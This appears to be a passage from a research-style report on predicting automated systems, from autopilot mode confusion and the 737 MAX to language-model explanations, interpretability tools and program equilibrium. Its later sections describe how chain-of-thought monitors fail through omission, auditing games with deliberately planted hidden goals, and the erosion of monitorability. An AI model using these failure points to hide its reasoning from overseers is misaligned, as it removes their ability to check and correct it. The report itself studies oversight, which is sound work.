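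Designers also have to choose how stiff to make the spring. A stiffer spring gives more help when the machine is right but is harder to overpower when it is wrong. Drivers prefer weak guidance, according to *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019). An earlier system pulled harder as the car strayed from the centre of the lane, but this made drivers' conflicts with the machine stronger and so increased their effort. It also left no room for drivers who were content to be slightly off centre. Zwaan and colleagues instead based the strength on how soon the car would cross the lane marking.

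People who control a robot arm remotely can also see the machine's plan before it acts. Many systems base their help on the operator's recent movements, which makes it hard for the operator to tell what help they will get. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) describes a system that bases its help on where the gripper is pointing now. The software extends a line from the gripper to the first surface it meets, searches nearby for a workable grasp and displays the result as a "ghost" gripper. The operator can change the suggestion by pointing the gripper elsewhere, and the arm moves to the suggested grasp only when they hold down a button.

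Searching a wider area would turn up more suitable grasps, but the ghost would jump around more as the operator moved. Designers can therefore narrow the search to make the suggestions easier to predict, though the machine would be somewhat less able to help. Walker tested only one search area, so the best balance is unclear.

Twenty people used a simulated arm to pull coloured blocks out of a pile and stack them. They averaged about 1.1 failed grasps with the pointing system, 2.5 with one that inferred their goal from their movements and 4.2 with no help. They felt more in control of the pointing system's suggestions, by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their understanding only slightly higher, at 4.6 compared with 4.3, which was not a significant difference. People may be able to steer a machine well without feeling that they understand it much better, although a study this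 small could have missed a real difference in understanding.

### Losing track of the mode

Many machines respond to the same command differently depending on their mode. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with cockpit automation. They found that even experienced pilots could lose track of its mode, especially when it changed without a command from them. Their 1995 paper is called *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

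An automation surprise occurs when a machine behaves differently from what its operator expects. Mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about the current mode, is a common cause. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) examines an example from a NASA study of 22 airline crews in flight simulators. The captain of a simulated MD-88 airliner was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. He entered that altitude in the autopilot, which armed a function to stop the climb there.

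Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the function, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into its climbing mode, with nothing to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The only sign that the function was no longer armed was a blank label on the display. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, high enough to enter airspace that might have been assigned to another aircraft.

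The captain's expectation was reasonable, because a few seconds earlier, adjusting the rate of climb would have changed only how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

### Searching for surprises with a computer

Rushby found the problem by comparing two simple descriptions. One covers the autopilot's mode and whether the altitude function is armed. The other describes a plausible pilot's model, which contains a single fact: whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The descriptions agree as long as

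pilot expects a stop = altitude function armed or autopilot levelling off.

A program then tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that breaks this condition. This is a form of model checking, which engineers also use to find faults in computer hardware. The program found the captain's surprise in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms the altitude function | Climbing, function armed | Aircraft will stop |
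| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off, function disarmed | Aircraft will stop |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climbing, function disarmed | Aircraft will stop |

Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had found the same fault by hand and proposed keeping the function armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby made that change, the program found that a pilot who set the aircraft to hold its current altitude would now disarm the function without meaning to. Correcting this exposed another problem. A pilot who pressed the arming button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect to cancel the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Once the autopilot ignored the button during that phase, the two descriptions agreed in all seven states that the system could reach.

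The same method can test displays. Rushby let the imaginary pilot forget whether the function was armed, which produced many mismatches. A light showing whether the function was actually armed prevented surprises after the pilot's actions, provided the pilot checked the light before each action. The method could also show when a machine is too complicated. If even the simplest model that matches its behavior has many states, people probably can't operate the machine reliably.

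In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that also takes the display into account. It looks for displays that show the wrong mode, mode changes that the user could trigger without being told about them, and mode changes that the user expects to be available but that aren't.

A model checker covers every situation that might arise for a simplified pilot, while test pilots can try only a small fraction of what might happen. Nobody can read a real pilot's mental model, so Rushby builds one from sources such as training materials. The check also misses problems such as a pilot being too busy to look at the light. It needs a machine whose relevant states someone can list, which is easier for an autopilot than for a robot run by a large neural network.

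### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did not tell pilots of the 737 MAX about its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so they could not have had an accurate model of it. MCAS could push the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. Boeing added it because the aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling. The system relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US House transportation committee concluded in its final report in 2020 that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots.

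On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor. According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS, an automatic trim system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column would have interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but it didn't stop MCAS. Pressing the trim switches stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

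Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it promptly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The tests therefore poorly predicted what pilots would do. The pilots' training had also left them poorly prepared to predict what the aircraft would do.

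After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and how to respond if it acted wrongly, but this knowledge was not enough to give the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 control of the system. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on their plane. The crew cut off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not trim the plane by hand. MCAS acted again after the electric trim came back on, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

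Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the aircraft's nose rose too high. It also limited the system's authority so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column.

### Taking back control in an emergency

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are poorly prepared to take over when an automated system fails. Designers automate most of the work and leave operators the tasks they can't automate. Operators then get little practice and spend their time on tiring monitoring, yet have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. They may therefore need more training than people who do the whole job by hand.

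Researchers can easily measure the problem in automated driving by timing how long drivers need to take over after a warning. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer when using a handheld device and reacted faster in urgent situations.

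The average time drivers need to take over is a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give them. In a simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take control when there was no emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, but the slowest took almost 26. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping normally give drivers at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself, and ten seconds would have been too short for that driver.

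Drivers who have taken back the wheel may still not be driving well. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A short takeover time can therefore give a false impression of safety if the driver has to swerve immediately.

People who are already watching a machine can also act late, as they did with the robot arm that put shapes into holes. There may be too few people to answer every request for help, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

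### How the demands differ from those on an agent acting alone

A surprising move by an agent acting alone may be harmless, as with AlphaGo. In shared control, a surprising movement interferes with what the person is doing, even if it leads to the right place. Some users of the planning system resisted it for this reason. They needed to predict both its next movement and its destination, and to know how much authority it had and how to override it.

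The machine also needs a model of the person, including how the person reacts to its help. This makes a track record harder to transfer, because it reflects the behavior of both the person and the machine. A steering system that works well with attentive test drivers may do worse with drivers who have come to rely on it, even though the software is the same.

A person can make an imperfect machine worth using if they can step in soon enough. In the earlier example, a reviewer cut the loss from a mistake from 99 to 1, which lowered the required success rate to 50%. If the person catches only 90% of the mistakes in time, the average loss per mistake is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.8, and the machine has to be right about 92% of the time. If they catch half, it has to be right 98% of the time, almost as often as if it acted alone.

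## Predicting language-model agents from their explanations and internals

A reviewer who wants to catch nine out of ten of a refund program's mistakes needs some idea of where to look. Unlike an autopilot or a robot arm, a program built on a language model can describe its reasons in ordinary language. Its developers can also inspect the numbers it computes to produce each word. In 2026 several research groups measured whether these descriptions and numbers help an observer predict what a model will do.

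### What an observer can read

Suppose a refund agent turns down a customer's second claim in a week. Its actions show that it opened the customer's file, looked up the policy and sent a refusal. Its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it wrote while working, may mention that two claims in a week look suspicious. If someone asks it afterwards, its answer may cite a time limit in the policy instead. Its activations, the numbers inside its neural network as it processes each word, may contain traces of something that none of the text mentions. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds the messages that agents send each other. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

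*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought can be informative. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed number of layers for each word. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as written text. A model can therefore do some reasoning without writing it down, but a long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the chain of thought. People can usually follow this text because models learn to write from human language.

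Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do silently, but they don't have to. The refund agent can notice two claims in a week without writing anything down, so its chain of thought could leave out the fact that decided the case. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the text may contain only part of the relevant reasoning.

An explanation given after a decision is less directly tied to it, because the model may be working out a plausible reason much as an outsider would. Asking can still be useful, though. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a second AI system judged a model's behaviour better when it could read the chain of thought, and that asking the model follow-up questions also helped.

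Most of this research is about monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Predicting an agent's behavior requires more than monitoring it. A monitor only has to notice that the agent is about to refuse a valid claim, but a manager deciding whether to use the agent in another country needs to know how it will treat claims there before it handles any.

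### Testing an explanation by prediction

Researchers can test a model's explanation by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model does next. They can't compare the explanation with the model's true reasons, because nobody knows what those are. If an agent refuses to pay a claim "because it came after the 30-day limit", an observer should expect it to pay the same claim if it had arrived on day 29. If the agent would refuse that one too, the explanation was wrong or left something out.

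Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They asked a model a question, such as whether a patient with a certain medical profile has heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. They then chose a similar patient from the same records. A second model, the predictor, saw the original question and answer and the new patient's profile, and predicted the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. They then asked the first model about the new patient and scored both predictions against its answer.

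Their measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them, so the gain is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.275, or 34.7%. In 1,000 predictions, there would be 275 errors without explanations and about 180 with them. The difference of about 95 is a net figure, because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

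Dividing the improvement in accuracy by the room for improvement makes it fairer to compare easy and hard cases. An explanation that raises accuracy from 95% to 97.5% removes half of the errors, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth, although its raw improvement is four times as large. The resulting gain is 1 if explanations made prediction perfect, 0 if they made no difference, and negative if they made prediction worse.

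### How much explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Besides heart disease, the datasets covered diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who might leave their jobs, incomes in the 1994 American census, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about runaway cars. Except in the dilemmas, which have a different structure, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Every question had two possible answers. The results below are averages across the five models that served as predictors.

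| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations made all 18 models easier to predict, with gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about one time in five. Larger Qwen models gave better explanations than smaller ones, but the companies' strongest models showed no such trend. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer also made little or no difference. Better models may therefore not become easier to predict from their explanations.

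Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the first model's answer to change when it didn't. In cases where the answer stayed the same, predictors made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. The two strongest predictors made it least, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. By the normalised measure, explanations removed just under a quarter of the strong predictors' errors and about a third of the weak ones'.

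Some of the remaining errors arise because the models answer the same question differently on different occasions, which makes perfect prediction impossible. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two of the models, given how much their answers varied. For Qwen 3 32B it was 78%, compared with an actual gain of 36%, and for Gemma 3 27B it was 91%, compared with 35%. Most of the shortfall must have come from something else, such as reasons the explanations left out.

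### Explanations that misled every predictor

Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can make them worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models for which they list the figure. The two smallest models had the highest rates, and the larger ones were mostly between 6% and 9%. Some of these predictions might have been wrong without the explanation too, so the figures may overstate how often explanations caused the errors.

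In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women. The stated principle still implied going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Anyone who relied on the explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly and had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

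Outside this case, the data gives little support for the idea that models hide their biases. When models predicted incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to a task.

Explanations were least useful in the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. All the Gemma 3 models had negative gains on the dilemmas, although Gemma 3 4B had the best gain overall. Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30%, which means that an observer who would have been right 70% of the time would be right only about 61% of the time after reading its explanations. A model's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its explanations can be trusted on a particular kind of question.

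### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour only because it contains sensible reasoning about heart disease, which any competent model could supply. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The advantage held even when the other model was stronger.

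The models' own explanations had a small but real advantage over outsiders' explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own gave a gain of 35.9%. Those from outsiders who knew only the question and the answer gave 31.7%, nearly nine-tenths as much. Most of the usefulness of the models' explanations probably came from general good sense about the task, and a little from self-knowledge.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each learned from examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, from the same number of examples of the other's. A model with private access to its own workings should have predicted itself better than the other model could after identical training,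 but neither model did. Both studies' results can be true, because the other study compared explanations that models gave without special training, while this one measured what small models could learn from examples.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of explanation works best. In the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user helped more than the chain of thought. The chain of thought was about five times as long, which may have made the relevant point harder to find. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the reverse with three other models that answered questions about a passage of text. Chains of thought increased the share of exactly predicted answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 4.5 for explanations written afterwards.

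A difference between the tasks may explain this. Hong and Roth's predictors had to say how the model would answer a different question about the same passage, and the model's chain of thought often discussed parts of the passage relevant to that question. The chain of thought was nearly as useful for predicting other models. Llama's improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by 18 on average, so much of the benefit again came from information about the task.

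### People predicting a model

All the predictors so far were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to make the predictions instead. Each person saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, a follow-up to "Do all birds fly?" might ask whether some birds do. The participants guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

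Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct guesses in 700 and could easily be chance. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the gain is 5%. People's confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They did best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One person read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

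Language models acting as predictors in the same study improved by 15 points or more on average. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the models could also judge that the answer was impossible to infer, while people always had to guess. But on the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so it was a poor substitute for a person. The larger study's gains of 11% to 37% therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but not how much of it a human reader would pick up.

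### The case for looking inside

If explanations leave things out, an observer could try to examine the network itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for this in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that developers train language models instead of writing them line by line, so they can't rule out deception or a drive for power by checking the design, and good behaviour in tests doesn't rule them out either. He wanted a tool like a brain scan for models, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

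Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful. In his May 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that existing techniques leave much of a network unexplained, so an inspector who finds no deception can't conclude that there is none. He expected methods that study only behaviour to fall short too, and recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several. That July he co-authored the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which cites Amodei for the view that many risks would be easier to deal with if agents were interpretable. It adds that reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents will require further research breakthroughs.

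Both have since kept their positions but changed their emphasis. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems where it could measure progress with concrete tasks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still counts interpretability among the main defences against dangerous AI. He writes that it is especially valuable because it could in principle reveal what a model would do in a situation that nobody can test directly. This is the strongest reason for wanting interpretability in an autonomous agent, and it is also a claim about prediction that researchers can test.

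### Three tools for reading activations

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so people need a tool to translate it. Two of the tools below are autoencoders, which are trained to convert their input into another form and then rebuild the input from that form.

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a small number of active features from a very large collection. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a user might see "1960s television" and "charitable giving" instead of raw numbers. The labeled features can show which concepts are present, but not what the model is doing with them.

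A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. The user picks a word in the transcript and reads a sentence or two about what the network seems to represent at that point. This is easier to follow than a list of features, but the description may contain mistakes of its own.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The user chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks, for example, whether the model thinks the customer is lying. The answer's usefulness depends on the question, and a user who doesn't suspect the real cause of the model's behavior may never ask about it.

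### A test of whether the tools improve prediction

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested all three tools on ordinary behaviour. They sampled a model's responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function because it relied on the names of the inputs instead of working through the arithmetic. The function, randomNum, took two inputs named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 responses the model stated that entering 10 and 2 would produce numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

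For each experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The model either worked from the conversation and edit alone or could also use one tool up to five times.

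They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edit that mattered gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B, including results from repeating the test with two other predictors.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
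|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did having another AI system search overnight for better instructions for using each tool.

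The predictor did use the tools, and they sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma represented MiniLM's inability to write text, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect.

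In another case, the same tool misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different function. The tool's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. But when the investigator changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. Without the tool, the predictor had leaned towards the correct answer.

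As in the Twitch case, the tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only three cases. The descriptions also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% for those that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

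### Why the same tools do better in auditing games

Earlier tests of tools like these three had been more encouraging. In these tests, called auditing games, researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or goal and see whether an investigator can discover it. The tools gave investigators a clear advantage.

Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from how the behaviour arose. Training a model narrowly to do one odd thing tends to leave an out-of-place concept in its activations. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can list the concepts that are active as the model begins its reply and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, nothing stood out in this way. The cause was the word "max", which was plainly visible, but it was hard to know that it mattered.

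An auditing game therefore resembles a search for something planted, such as a backdoor. A company that wants to predict how its refund agent will behave next month has a problem more like the randomNum case, so success in auditing games is weak evidence that a tool will help the company.

### What the null result leaves open

The test covered tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter a network's internals and observe the effect, because using these is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to foresee. Such methods might do better, and so might ones that trace how one part of a network affects another. The causal link may also be present in the activations even if current tools can't detect it. Nobody knows how high a score was possible, since some effects may be unpredictable without a trial.

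Anyone who could ask these questions could also edit the prompt and observe the result. The tools are meant for questions that can't be answered that way, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers as a substitute. A tool that failed on the checkable questions could in theory succeed on the others, but people would have little reason to believe it, because they couldn't check its answers.

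Defenders of these tools sometimes reply that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five guesses at the cause. In every example, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but in these cases a language model could often have suggested the same cause without the tool.

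Training models to predict their own behaviour worked better than reading their activations. After learning from tens of thousands of prompt edits and their results, models became much better at predicting how further edits would affect their behaviour, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 working from the conversation. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

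### From the next answer to a long run of actions

In each of these tests, the observer predicts a single response to a question similar to one they have already seen. An autonomous agent may take hundreds of actions, each in a situation that its earlier actions helped to create. If an observer predicts each step with 82% accuracy, as with GPT-5.2's explanations, and errors are independent, they have about a 14% chance (0.82¹⁰) of predicting ten steps in a row correctly. Without explanations, accuracy is 72.5% per step, and the chance falls to about 4%. To predict all ten steps correctly 82% of the time, the observer would need 98% accuracy on each step.

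This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one way, because an observer rarely needs to predict every step. Someone who knows that a refund agent is trying to close cases quickly may not know which file it will open next, but can expect it to cut corners on complicated claims. Explanations that reveal a lasting aim could be more useful for predicting a long run than for predicting the next answer, and the tests above don't measure that.

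In other ways, the arithmetic overstates how well an observer could predict an agent. The tests give the observer the new question, but in a long run the observer also has to predict which situations will arise. The new situation may also differ from the old one in far more than two features. A manager who asks how an agent will behave in a new country has a harder problem than the person who couldn't tell how GPT-4 would respond to a changed condition.

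Part of the 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues came closer to these conditions. It used conversations from PETRI, a program that tests whether a model misbehaves by leading it through scenarios several turns long, with simulated users and tools. Models trained only on the usual mixture, mostly everyday conversations, also became better at predicting the effects of edits in these unfamiliar scenarios. But each prediction was still about the next response.

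Anthropic's reconstruction of its cybersecurity incidents involved long sequences of actions, but the researchers learned how Mythos 5 would behave by running it again. Amodei hoped for a prediction made before anyone could run such a test.

### Whether agents will stay readable

Any of these results could also go out of date when developers release a new model. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how people oversee AI systems, drawing on published research and 25 interviews with experts. Existing methods largely work on today's systems, but they depend on properties that are not guaranteed, such as reasoning in readable text. The report concluded that these properties are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

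AISI then tracked such properties while testing leading models before release. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. They also note that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended on long tasks. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects the chain of thought to become a less dependable guide as models grow more capable, although it calls its measures imperfect.

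The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how serious it would be to lose the ability to follow an agent's reasoning. Some thought that watching the agent's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, might be enough to prevent harm. That would protect a company from some of its agent's mistakes but wouldn't help the company predict them.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways that monitoring a chain of thought can fail. The chain of thought may omit necessary information, it may be hard to understand, or it may be clear but the observer still draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is the most serious because even a skilled reader can't make up for it. The researchers trained models to write chains of thought that help an observer, and this worked in several settings, including with models whose reasoning had become hard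 to monitor. They don't yet know how well the improvement survives further training, particularly as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down.

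## AI systems that have to predict each other

Suppose a travel company's refund agent pays a customer straight away and depends on an airline's agent to repay the airline's share. A different company wrote the airline's agent to serve that company's own interests, so the refund agent needs to predict whether the airline's agent will pay. It could use that agent's track record or the explanations that agent gives. Explanations helped language models predict each other in the tests described above.

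Programs also have options that people lack. The airline could hand over a copy of its agent, and the refund agent could run the copy on invented claims before dealing with the original. In principle, the refund agent could also read the other agent's code. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, notes in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that one person may have a vague idea of how another's brain works but can't run it. Copies of the same program also commonly meet, whereas people rarely face anyone so similar to themselves.

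### The prisoner's dilemma with readable code

Game theorists have studied what programs gain from reading each other's code in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each make one choice without knowing the other's. In Oesterheld's version, each player either takes 1 dollar (defects) or gives the other player 3 dollars (cooperates). The table shows what a player receives.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
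|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one dollar more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own money will therefore both defect and get $1 each, although they would have got $3 each by cooperating.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz had the players submit programs to choose for them, with each program receiving the other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One such pair consists of two copies of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

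Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but the outcome can still be unfair. Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit it to, which is 1 in this game. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4, but the first can't do better by changing its strategy, because the other program would then always defect.

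Cooperating only with an exact copy is also fragile. If one programmer writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two programs follow the same rule but defect against each other. Even an extra space would make them defect. The travel company and the airline would have to agree on the exact text of their programs in advance.

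### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

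Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other and they seem to face the same endless loop. By the theorem, if a proof system can prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if there is a proof of P, then it can prove P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then has four steps:

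1. The programs' code shows that □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each statement separately, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

A proof system usually can't prove that if a statement has a proof, then it is true. It can here because the programs act on the proof, which makes the statement true. The theorem avoids the loop with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." The system can prove that if the sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate. This is the sentence itself, so the sentence is now verified and the agents cooperate.

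FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

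### Cooperation by simulation

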